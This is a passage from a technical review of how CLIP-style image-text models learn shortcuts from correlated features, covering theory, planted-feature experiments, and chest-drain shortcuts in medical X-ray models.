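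$$s=(1+\sigma^2)\,u_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,u_{\text{background}}$$

Variation in the core feature adds $\sigma^2$ to its weight, while the background's weight cannot exceed 1. If $\sigma^2=1$ and $p$ is close to 1, the score is about $2u_{\text{core}}+u_{\text{background}}$. For a conflicting image from class +1, the score averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so it is above zero, and the model is right, 69% of the time. When the background agrees with the class, the average is 3 and the model is right 93% of the time.

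For supervised learning, Xue and colleagues use a theorem that Sagawa and colleagues proved in 2020:

| | All test images | Conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | At most 2/3 | At most 1/3 |
| Contrastive training, $\sigma^2=1$ | At least 81% | At least 69% |

No model could exceed 85% overall on this data, because the core features of the two classes overlap. On images like those in training, the contrastive model does worse than the supervised classifier, getting about 93% right compared with over 99%. The theorem assumes that the background hardly varies, that nearly all training images follow the correlation, and that images have at least about as many dimensions as there are training examples. With that many dimensions, a classifier can use the background for most images and fit the few exceptions using their random noise.

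A contrastive model can also learn about a feature from the captions of images in other classes. Xue and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every photograph of the class "tree" shows green leaves. A photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background, and if the caption mentions the tree, the contrastive model gets evidence that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier gets only the label "wolf". In the butterfly collection, a photo captioned "our dog chasing a butterfly across the patio" would provide the same kind of evidence about butterflies.

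Their model of this has $m$ pairs of classes. Each pair has a core feature of strength 1 and a background feature of strength $\alpha$, which go together perfectly in that pair's own training images. In the images of other classes, both features appear more faintly, scaled down by a factor $\beta$, and independently of each other. If captions mention such features at a rate $\pi$, the weights towards the core word are

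$$\text{core: }\frac{1+\pi(m-1)\beta^2}{m}\qquad\text{background: }\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

Each time the core feature appears in another class and is mentioned in the caption, its weight increases, while the background's weight does not change. With $\alpha=10$, $\beta=1/3$ and captions that mention everything, contrastive training reaches 100% accuracy if there are enough classes, while supervised learning cannot exceed 60%.

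By the theorem's formula, those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ require about 3,600 classes. For a weaker background with $\alpha=2$, $\pi(m-1)$ must exceed 63. Captions then have to mention 13% of the features from other classes if there are 1,000 classes, and 64% if there are 200. With 20 classes, even complete captions are not enough. The exact thresholds come from a toy model, but a fine-tuning set with a dozen kinds of product or disease seems unlikely to benefit much this way.

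### The effect of caption detail

Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, so Xue and colleagues also analysed incomplete ones. In the cow example, let $\pi_{\text{core}}$ be the probability that a caption describes the individual cow instead of just saying "cow". The weight of the core feature falls from $1+\sigma^2$ to $1+\pi_{\text{core}}\sigma^2$. (The paper's main theorem has $\pi_{\text{core}}$ squared, but its definition and the proof in the appendix both lead to the unsquared version.)

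These are the accuracies for $\sigma^2=1$, a nearly perfect correlation and a background that hardly varies:

| Captions that describe the individual cow | Conflicting cases | Background agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% |
| 25% | 58% | 96% |
| 50% | 63% | 95% |
| All | 69% | 93% |

If captions say only "cow", the cow and the grass have equal weights and cancel out on average, so the model does no better than guessing when the two conflict. That accuracy is still above the limit of 1/3 for supervised learning. In the model with many classes, accuracy is at most 50% if the captions mention too few features from other classes, which is always true of captions that name only the class.

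In the cow example, describing the background in more detail does not change the weight of the look of grass towards "cow". Captions that distinguish "dry yellow grass" from "short green grass" only increase its weight towards words about grass. The reason is the same as in the butterfly example, where mentioning flowers did not help.

A team that wants better captions might therefore gain more from details that distinguish one butterfly from another, as in "a painted lady with its wings half open," than from describing the surroundings, as in "a butterfly on a pink flower." This advice depends on the linear model, and captions that mention the flower would still help an auditor who searches the text.

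### Experiments on digits and photographs

Xue and colleagues used handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds to test the effect of caption detail. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high digits had a red one, with three shades of each colour. In the test set, all six shades were equally likely for every digit.

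Each caption was a list of 200 numbers rather than a sentence, with information about the digit in the first position and about the colour in the second. A specific caption had the value for the exact digit or shade, while a vague one had the average for all low digits or all blues. The researchers varied how often captions were specific about each feature, trained a small image network with CLIP's loss, and compared it with a supervised network.

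The results matched the theory. When captions usually gave the exact digit, the contrastive model beat the supervised one on test images with random colours. The contrastive model's accuracy dropped considerably as captions became vaguer about the digit, but hardly changed with how precisely they described the shade. The supervised network was the most accurate on test images that kept the training correlation, so it had learned the training task well. The experiment is a clean test of the mechanism in a non-linear network, but its "text" is far more orderly than captions written by people.

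Xue and colleagues also ran experiments on captioned photographs from COCO and from a part of Conceptual Captions with 296,801 images. To save computing time, in most runs they left CLIP's pretrained encoders unchanged and trained only a small network on top of each. They tested the models on data like the training set and on six versions of ImageNet, which include drawings and unusual viewpoints. Among models with the same accuracy on data like the training set, contrastive models did better on the ImageNet versions than supervised ones. Replacing the captions with class names reduced this advantage.

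In separate runs, they trained all of CLIP from scratch and removed the contrast between pairs of the same class from the loss. This also made the models less robust. The small networks had not shown this effect, possibly because they had too little capacity.

These runs are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the digit experiment. The unchanged encoders had already learned from OpenAI's 400 million pairs, so the runs mostly compare ways of training the last few layers. The contrastive models' accuracy dropped less on the ImageNet versions, but it was lower on familiar data to begin with, so the two kinds of model ended up with similar accuracy. None of the runs tracked a known incidental feature, so the smaller drop could have causes other than fewer shortcuts.

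### Is it the text or the images?

A year earlier, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) had instead attributed CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the variety of its training images, and hardly at all to the text or the contrastive loss.

They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on changed images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict:

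$$\text{effective robustness}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is a curve fitted to standard ImageNet models. The measure is needed because models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on changed ones too.

To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text, using a contrastive loss, and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

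They then tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. Using 14.8 million Flickr images from a collection called YFCC, they trained an image encoder without any text. They gave ImageNet labels to the 11% of images whose title or description contained exactly one class name, and trained a classifier on those. It was nearly as good as a CLIP model trained on all the images with their text:

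| | ImageNet | Average on changed images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on YFCC | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Image-only training, then labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The captions may explain part of the disagreement. One ImageNet photograph of a rocking chair comes with the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a joke about somebody's mother having left the building. The class name appears in the text of 94% of the images, but that text may describe little of what distinguishes one rocking chair from another. The theory of Xue and colleagues predicts almost no benefit from such captions. Fang and colleagues showed that adding ordinary web text to these images did not improve robustness, which leaves open whether careful descriptions would.

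Later experiments support Fang and colleagues' conclusion about the images, but suggest that contrastive training also plays some role. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs alone or together with clip art, paintings and other styles, using training sets of similar size. They then tested the models on sketches, which they had not deliberately included in either training set. Accuracy was 19.5% for models trained on photographs alone and 30.1% for those trained on the mixture. Supervised classifiers also became more robust when trained on more styles, but CLIP outperformed them when trained on the same mixtures.

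Kempf and colleagues also found what looks like a shortcut. Adding sketches of some classes to the mixture lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. When they added sketches of unrelated objects instead, accuracy rose to 36.9%. They suggest that the model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched. The covariance formula would predict this, because training strengthens the association between the look of a pencil line and the words that accompany it.

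Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the contrastive loss gives no extra protection against shortcuts. They base this on a theoretical analysis and on fine-tuning CLIP with planted shortcuts. They also collected 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. One CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. CLIP models trained on other data had similar problems with these photographs, while supervised ImageNet models were less affected.

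Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which a CLIP model did worst, so the comparison with ImageNet models is not neutral. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) adds that a drop in accuracy between backgrounds does not prove reliance on the background. For instance, the bears on grass might be harder to tell from other species. The collection is still good evidence that a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images can still rely on the background.

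The case for varied images is stronger because several groups have found the effect in full training runs, whereas the main evidence for rich captions comes from theory, simulated captions and small networks. The two explanations are compatible, since an image of a butterfly on a fence weakens the correlation between butterflies and flowers, while a caption that describes the butterfly strengthens the core feature.

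### Why fine-tuning loses the variety

A web collection contains butterflies on hands, fences, T-shirts and museum pins. A specialist collection may come from one photographer, with one kind of camera, in one season, and show nearly all of its butterflies on flowers. Fine-tuning on the narrower collection adjusts the model to that collection's correlations.

The linear model illustrates how little adjustment this may take. Suppose that 60% of butterfly images and 40% of others contained flowers in the original training data, which gives the flower a weight of 0.2. With the same strengths as before, a butterfly without flowers scores 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the model classifies it correctly. If fine-tuning moves the flower's weight steadily from 0.2 towards 0.8, the covariance in the fine-tuning set, the score falls below zero once the weight passes 0.25, about 8% of the way.

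Studies of real models also find that robustness falls, although they used class labels for the further training. Andreassen and others, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness declines almost continuously during fine-tuning. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports a significant drop after training only a final classification layer on ImageNet, with CLIP's image encoder left unchanged. The encoder kept all its features, and the new layer learned from ImageNet which of them to use.

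Fine-tuning on image-text pairs differs because the captions can still describe variation within a class. How much this helps depends on what they contain. Product descriptions that give the cut and fabric of each dress should help more than reports that repeat the same phrase for every patient with the same finding.

### Limits of the linear model

The covariance formula shows how an unnamed feature can gain weight, but it doesn't reliably predict how much weight the feature gets in a real model. One reason is that the formula assumes a simplified loss in which every pair always has the same influence. In CLIP's loss, a pair's influence is proportional to $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the right match. If $P$ is 0.99 for each of the 900 typical photographs and 0.5 for each of the 100 exceptions, the exceptions together have more than five times as much influence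 (50 against 9). This may lead the model to use the butterfly, though a large network can also respond by memorizing the exceptions.

Whether the model learns a shortcut also depends on how it handles correlated features. *When to Align, When to Predict* (Van Assel, Regev and colleagues, 2026) studies linear encoders under whitening, which requires their outputs to have equal variance and be uncorrelated with each other. Training then favors the combination of image features that correlates best with the text. In the butterfly example, the butterfly feature alone matches the word perfectly, so the flower would get a weight of zero and the shortcut would disappear.

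The shortcut returns if the butterfly feature is noisy. When random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same size as the feature itself, is added to the butterfly feature, the best weights for butterfly and flower are in the ratio 9 to 10. The butterfly feature is only half as strong as the flower feature, so the flower again decides the answer for a typical image. Whether a linear model learns the shortcut therefore depends on the loss and on how noisy the core feature is, even when the correlation in the data stays the same.

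Van Assel and colleagues also simulated linear encoders with a CLIP-style loss. These behaved much like the whitened encoders, which recovered the shared signal almost perfectly until the correlation between irrelevant features in the two kinds of data reached about 0.75. This suggests that the simple covariance formula may overstate the danger. However, the irrelevant features in the simulation appeared in both kinds of data and were uncorrelated with the signal, so the simulation did not cover cases like a flower that tends to appear with butterflies but that no caption mentions.

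*CovMatch* (2025) describes a method for compressing a large set of image-text pairs into a small artificial set that can stand in for it. In linear contrastive learning, matching the covariances between images and text is enough. But with real encoders, matching only those covariances gave poorer results, partly because the average features of the small and large sets drifted apart.

Linear encoders also cannot represent combinations of features. In the formula, a flower adds the same amount to the "butterfly" score whether it is under an insect or in a vase. A deep network can learn that petals count only when there are wings nearby, or it can learn a more specific shortcut, such as a blurred pink background. The strength of a feature, such as 0.5 for the butterfly, also cannot be determined from the photograph alone, because it depends on what the encoder learned before fine-tuning. Two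 models can therefore learn different things from the same thousand pairs.

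## When does a correlation in the data become a shortcut in the model?

Researchers can test whether a correlation becomes a shortcut by planting one in the training data and checking whether the model's answers come to depend on the planted feature. They have done this with numbers, coloured rectangles, everyday objects and camera settings, and the results range from total reliance on the feature to no consistent effect. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), features that occur together provide a statistical signal, and whether that signal becomes a shortcut depends on what the model learns to represent.

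### Numbers shared by image and caption

Bleeker and colleagues gave models an easy way to match images with captions. They assigned each image a six-digit number, pasted it across the top of the picture as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each of its five captions. A photograph of a baseball player, for example, had "1 0 1 9 9 2" in both places. The number has no meaning, but a model that can read it can match every training pair from it alone.

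They fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30k (31,000 images) and on COCO (123,287 images), and also trained a smaller dual encoder, VSE++, from scratch on each. Both models used CLIP's loss. The test was to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. Recall at $k$, or $R_k$, is the percentage of searches with a right answer among the top $k$ results, and the total score is

$$\text{recall sum}=\sum_{k\in\{1,5,10\}}\left(R_k^{\text{image}\to\text{text}}+R_k^{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right)$$

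with a maximum of 600. Models trained with the numbers scored a perfect 600 when the test pairs also had them. These are the scores on test pairs without numbers:

| | CLIP, Flickr30k | CLIP, COCO | VSE++, Flickr30k | VSE++, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without numbers | 543.5 | 447.5 | 409.0 | 363.8 |
| Trained with numbers | 436.2 | 149.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

VSE++ had learned only the numbers. On Flickr30k, it ranked the right image first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 images. Training on the numbers also made CLIP worse than it was before fine-tuning, though it kept some of its ability.

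The digits might have lowered CLIP's score simply by covering part of the picture or confusing the text encoder. Bleeker and colleagues tested this by putting numbers only in the images or only in the captions, and the score did not drop. The image-only result may not apply to other features that captions never mention. Those numbers had no relation to any word in the captions, whereas an unmentioned flower still tends to appear in images whose captions include the word "butterfly".

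Another experiment varied how much the number gave away. If each pair in a batch of $N$ gets one of $2^n$ numbers at random, the average number of other pairs with the same number is

$$\frac{N-1}{2^n}$$

In a batch of 128 pairs, each number appears in an average of about 16 pairs for $n=3$, one for $n=7$ and 0.1 for $n=10$. As $n$ increased, the models did worse on test pairs without numbers. When every pair had the same number ($n=0$), CLIP's score did not change.

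Bleeker and colleagues relate these results to the idea of a minimally sufficient representation. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. An image vector $z$ is sufficient for a caption $t$ if it keeps all the information that the image $x$ shares with the caption:

$$I(z;t)=I(x;t)$$

A sufficient vector is minimally sufficient if no other sufficient vector contains less information about the image. For the photograph of boats, a vector that is minimally sufficient for "a couple of boats and a red car" leaves out the street, although another correct caption mentions it. Bleeker and colleagues prove that such a vector is incomplete whenever the captions differ in this way, but they assume that contrastive training produces minimally sufficient vectors.

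In the experiment, VSE++ learned less than this theory predicts, missing even the content that all five captions share, such as the boats. A vector that encodes only the number is not sufficient by the formal definition, but it is enough to match every training pair, which is all the training loss measures.

Bleeker and colleagues also tried two remedies. Latent target decoding trains the model to reconstruct a summary of each caption from its text vector, so the vector has to contain more than the number. Implicit feature modification lowers the similarity of true pairs and raises that of mismatched pairs during training, so the features the model currently uses are no longer enough to tell them apart. For CLIP, latent target decoding recovered about a quarter of the lost score on both Flickr30k and COCO, while implicit feature modification recovered 55% on Flickr30k and 26% on COCO. For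 VSE++, latent target decoding recovered 67% on Flickr30k and 19% on COCO, and implicit feature modification had no effect.

These numbers are an extreme case because, unlike a flower under a butterfly, they are unique to each image, always correct and present in the caption.

### Features that captions need not mention

The 620 training sets that Varma and colleagues built are closer to ordinary fine-tuning data. In the 100 sets of digits or clothes, the planted feature was the unmentioned red rectangle, and in the 520 sets of COCO photographs, it was an ordinary object or a person.

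They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on each set using three random seeds, for a total of 1,860 runs per starting model, and left the text encoder unchanged. In the test images, the feature was not correlated with the class.

Suppose the rectangle goes with the digit nine. Varma and colleagues measured two gaps in accuracy:

$$\epsilon_1=\mathrm{acc}(\text{nine, with})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{nine, without})$$

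$$\epsilon_2=\max_{y\neq\text{nine}}\big[\mathrm{acc}(y\text{, without})-\mathrm{acc}(y\text{, with})\big]$$

"With" and "without" refer to the rectangle. The shortcut counted as learned only if both gaps exceeded 10 percentage points for all three seeds. A model that recognizes 95% of nines with the rectangle and 80% without it has $\epsilon_1=15$. If its largest drop on another digit is 5 points, the shortcut doesn't count as learned. Requiring both gaps helps rule out other explanations. For example, a rectangle that merely made digits harder to see would increase $\epsilon_2$ but reduce $\epsilon_1$.

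Varma and colleagues report 654 valid settings for two versions of CLIP, RN50 and the larger RN101, but not how many training sets these came from. The settings seem to count each seed separately. There are 129 synthetic settings for RN50, which is more than the 100 synthetic training sets, and all four counts are divisible by three. The number of training sets in this table is therefore an inference:

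| | Valid settings | Training sets that produced the shortcut | Training sets built | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50, digits and clothes | 129 | 43 | 100 | 43% |
| RN50, photographs | 171 | 57 | 520 | 11% |
| RN101, digits and clothes | 162 | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| RN101, photographs | 192 | 64 | 520 | 12% |

If this reading is right, most of the planted correlations did not become consistent shortcuts, and in photographs only about one in nine did. The starting model also mattered, since RN101 learned the shortcut from 11 more of the synthetic sets than RN50 did. An auditor who finds a correlation in the data therefore still has to test whether the model learned it.

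The other training sets may still have produced some reliance on the shortcut, because the criterion excludes a model with gaps of 9 points, or with large gaps for only two of the three seeds. Where the shortcut did appear, it was often strong, with both gaps exceeding 20 points in 369 of the 654 settings and 40 points in 168. The criterion uses only accuracy after fine-tuning, so CLIP may have learned some of the links between everyday objects before fine-tuning. The shares are also a poor estimate of how often shortcuts arise naturally, because the experimenters chose which features to pair and how strongly.

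### Strength of the correlation

Cameras and image software leave traces in a picture's pixels that people can rarely see and that caption writers have no reason to mention. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such traces in *Invisible Shortcuts* to test how a correlation's strength affects what a model learns. The traces can correlate with a picture's subject. For instance, football pictures in the web collection Re-LAION-2B tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

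Their most controlled experiment used class labels. They defined 22 ways of compressing a JPEG image and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's compression with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise, so Cramér's V roughly equaled $p$. They trained a new network for each of seven values of $p$, from 0 to 100%.

To measure reliance on compression, they classified each test image by comparing it with labelled images. In one version of the test, the images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all the others had a different one. In the other version, this was reversed. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

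$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{correct class matches}}-A_{\text{other classes match}}\right|$$

A model that ignores compression has $\Delta=0$. As $p$ increased, so did $\Delta$. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed for weak correlations but dropped for strong ones.

But accuracy rose with $p$ when the test images followed the same compression pattern as the training images. A team that tests a model on held-out images from its own collection could therefore see better results as the shortcut gets stronger.

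Cramér's V does not capture everything that matters about a correlation. Stojnić and colleagues also tried giving some classes their own fixed compression and the rest random compression. This affected the network more than an imperfect correlation in every class did. One likely reason is that the fully correlated classes contained no exceptions that would train the network not to rely on compression.

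They then trained models from scratch with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from Re-LAION-2B. They used software to sort the captions into 6,238 topics and used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the topics correlated with camera make, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. One set was a random sample, with a value of 0.26. They selected images for the other two to make the correlation stronger in one (0.40) and weaker in the other (0.17).

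Stojnić and colleagues tested how well models could find a picture of the same subject as the query taken with a different type of camera, such as a digital camera instead of a smartphone. They compared the results when the wrong answers came from the query's type of camera and when they came from the other type. The difference was consistently larger for models trained on the strongly correlated set and usually smaller for those trained on the weakly correlated set. The weakly correlated set also gave the best general accuracy.

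The experiment changed the correlation by changing which images were in the set, so other differences could have contributed to the effect, although the most common topics stayed much the same. It is still good evidence that CLIP-style training can use a feature that captions do not mention. Training was from scratch on millions of varied images, so the effect may be larger or smaller when fine-tuning on a few thousand.

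### How easy the feature is to detect

Stojnić and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify an image's compression from the output of each of the network's five blocks of layers. It did well after two blocks, whether or not the network had trained on a strong correlation. In the deepest layers, the compression became harder to identify in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet and easier in the network trained on a strong planted correlation. A network can therefore detect a feature without relying on it.

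They could also reduce the reliance by making the traces harder to detect. In another experiment, they trained a network on ordinary ImageNet, then trained a new one while randomly changing the colours of the images, blurring them and turning some of them grey:

| | Usual training | With added colour changes, blur and grey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Effect of compression ($\Delta$) | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
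| Effect of resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Effect of camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

Both networks learned from the same photographs and labels, and so from the same correlations, but one relied on the traces about half as much. This remedy would probably do little to reduce reliance on flowers, which are still easy to recognize in a blurred or grey photograph.

Ease of detection may also help explain why Varma and colleagues found more shortcuts with images of digits and clothes than with photographs. A red rectangle looks much the same in every image, whereas people on couches vary in size, clothing and posture. But the experiment can't isolate this effect, because the two kinds of training set also differed in other ways. The synthetic tests had ten classes and the photographic ones two to five, the photographs had real captions, and CLIP could probably already recognize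 couches better than handwritten nines.

A planted correlation can also make a model sensitive to features that nobody planted. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained on correlated compression became more sensitive to resizing, camera make and aperture. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general, so an auditor who finds sensitivity to one such trace should test for others.

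### What the model already knows

In the experiment with numbers, CLIP kept much more of its ability than VSE++, which suggests that earlier training gives some protection. But the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a better comparison, which used the same network with two kinds of earlier training. The researchers added watermarks to chest X-rays to match their diagnostic labels, then fine-tuned each version of the network on the labels.

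The conventionally trained network had an AUC of 0.992 when the watermarks in the test images matched the labels and 0.012 when they pointed to the wrong labels, which means it ranked almost every pair of images in the wrong order. The network first trained on images and text also used the watermarks, but much less, and it was often right when they were misleading.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, includes few blond men, and models trained on its hair-colour labels tend to do worse on them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar problem for a classifier trained on a version of CelebA with mostly blonde women and non-blond men. Yang and colleagues tested CLIP without fine-tuning it on CelebA and found that its accuracy did not fall for blond men, so they left the dataset out of their study of how to correct shortcuts. Their finding shows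 that CLIP had not learned to link hair colour with gender from its own training data, but it might still learn to do so if fine-tuned on CelebA.

Yang and colleagues did fine-tune CLIP on Waterbirds, using captions made from the class labels. Bird type and background are strongly correlated in the training set, with a Cramér's V of 0.87, so one might expect fine-tuning to make CLIP rely more on the background. Instead, worst-group accuracy rose:

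| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with CLIP's loss | After training with an ordinary classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 77.1% | 54.4% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 34.0% | 89.7% | 58.1% |

Part of the improvement probably came from learning which birds count as "waterbirds" in the dataset. Before fine-tuning, the ViT version recognized only 34.0% of waterbirds on land, but it also missed almost half of those on water, where the background should have helped. The ResNet version shows a shortcut more clearly, since it recognized 93.4% of landbirds on land but only 44.9% of those on water. Fine-tuning raised its worst-group accuracy but lowered its average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.3%.

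A team with only free text would probably get worse results than these. Yang and colleagues used subgroup labels to choose the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A team without those labels might stop training at a point where the model relies more on the background.

They also trained only the projection layers, which convert each encoder's output into the final image and text vectors. In preliminary tests, leaving both encoders unchanged gave better average and worst-group accuracy. Keeping the encoders fixed limits how much fine-tuning can damage what CLIP has learned, but the projection layers can still give more weight to an incidental feature that the encoders detect.

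Varma and colleagues froze only the text encoder, which keeps the vector for "butterfly" fixed. The image encoder can still learn to move the vectors for pictures of flowers towards it, and all the shortcuts in their test bed arose under this setup. They did not repeat the experiment with a trainable text encoder, so it is unclear whether freezing it made shortcuts less common.

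## What shortcuts appear in models trained on medical images and reports?

Some of the clearest real examples of shortcuts come from medicine, partly because of how hospitals produce images and text. Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question about a patient, so they have no reason to describe everything in the image. Medical datasets are also much smaller than web datasets, and CheXzero's training set was about a thousandth the size of CLIP's. Much of the equipment visible in a medical image is there because of the diagnosis, so a tube in an X-ray can mean that a doctor has already found the disease.

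### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. A shortcut can develop as follows:

1. A patient arrives short of breath. The first X-ray shows the pneumothorax, sometimes only as a thin line where the edge of the lung has pulled away, and the report names it.
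2. A doctor inserts a drain.
3. The hospital takes more X-rays to check the drain and the lung. The reports still use the word "pneumothorax", if only to say that it is smaller.
4. The patient has now contributed one image-text pair without a drain and several with one. Across many such patients, most images whose reports describe a pneumothorax also show a drain.
5. Contrastive training raises the similarity of these images and reports. A drain has a sharp outline and may be easier to detect than the edge of the lung, so the model links the look of a drain with the word "pneumothorax".
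6. The next patient arrives without a drain. A model that relies on drains gives this X-ray too low a score for "pneumothorax".

This last patient most needs the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. The shortcut can also cause false alarms, because doctors use the same tubes to drain fluid and blood. Whether relying on drains is legitimate depends on the task. Someone searching an archive for patients who have had a pneumothorax could reasonably use drains as evidence, but drains don't help find new cases.

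Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect in an ordinary classifier trained on class labels from NIH-CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for these and 0.77 for those without a drain, a difference that the overall AUC of 0.87 did not show.

If a model has to rank both kinds of pneumothorax above the same set of other images, its overall AUC is a weighted average:

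$$\mathrm{AUC}=w\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{drain}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

where $w$ is the share of pneumothoraces with a drain. With $w=0.8$, the two results above average 0.91. In an emergency department where only 10% of patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain, the same model would have an AUC of 0.79. (The published overall figure is 0.87 rather than 0.91, so the three numbers probably don't come from exactly the same comparison.)

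### Models trained on reports

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six CLIP-type models, including CheXzero and MedCLIP (*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, 2025). They had the models classify the 25,596 test images of NIH-CXR14 zero-shot and measured performance separately for images with and without drains.

Their main measure starts from the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when most of the images that a model ranks at the top really have the disease. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to $\pi$, the share of images with the disease. The adjusted version is

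$$\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\text{adj}}=1-\frac{\log \mathrm{AUPRC}}{\log \pi}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains. If 10% of the images show the disease, a difference of 0.30 means that the unadjusted AUPRC is twice as high, and a difference of 0.09 means that it is about a quarter higher.

The abstract attributes the pattern to all six models, but according to the detailed results, CXR-CLIP was the exception. It may have been too weak to show the effect, since its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

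Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They kept its image encoder fixed and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of the encoder's 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, here pneumothorax, from the encoder's output at one point. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without.

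They also checked calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, the disease is present in about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70%. The final probe was poorly calibrated and overconfident, slightly less so for images with drains. To see where in the network confidence arose, they measured how far each probe's prediction was from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, most for images with a pneumothorax. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

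In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, small objects such as a red square affected confidence mainly in the later layers, so the result fits a drain shortcut. But the visible signs of a pneumothorax are also confined to one part of the image and might affect confidence in the same layers. Confidence was also measured as distance from 0.5, which doesn't show which answer the probe favored, so the higher confidence for drains in images without a pneumothorax could mean that the probe was surer of the wrong answer or of the right one.

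### Choosing the images for comparison

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may not be comparable with the much smaller gap between 0.840 and 0.812, because an AUC depends on which images without the disease the model has to rank below those with it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues apparently had drain labels only for the pneumothorax images, so they would have compared pneumothorax images with drains and those without drains against the same mixture of other images. Pedersen and colleagues list drain labels for all their test images, which suggests that they calculated one AUC among images with drains and another among images without them.

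An invented model shows how much this matters. It gives an image a score of 1 if there is a drain and 0 if there isn't, and 10% of the images without a pneumothorax contain a drain. These are its AUCs:

| | Pneumothorax with drain | Pneumothorax without drain |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with all images without pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Compared only with images that match on drains | 0.50 | 0.50 |

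The model uses only drains, yet the matched comparison shows no gap. If a drain adds the same amount to every score, it cannot change the ranking among images that all have drains. The small gap in MedCLIP is therefore poor evidence that the shortcut is small. Likewise, if Sourget and colleagues matched their images this way, a fixed increase in score for drains would not explain the gaps they found. Differences between treated and untreated patients or errors in the drain labels might explain them.

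The score itself is more informative, especially in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) examined these scores in classifiers they had trained on class labels. The classifiers predicted a higher probability of pneumothorax when there was a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Differences in pneumothorax size can't explain the higher scores in patients without one. Patients with drains still differ from others in their general health, but the pattern is what a drain shortcut would produce.

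### Labelling the drains afterwards

A radiologist found the drain shortcut by reviewing the classifier's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. NIH-CXR14 has labels for 14 diseases but none for drains, so the radiologist had to label drains in the test images to measure the effect.

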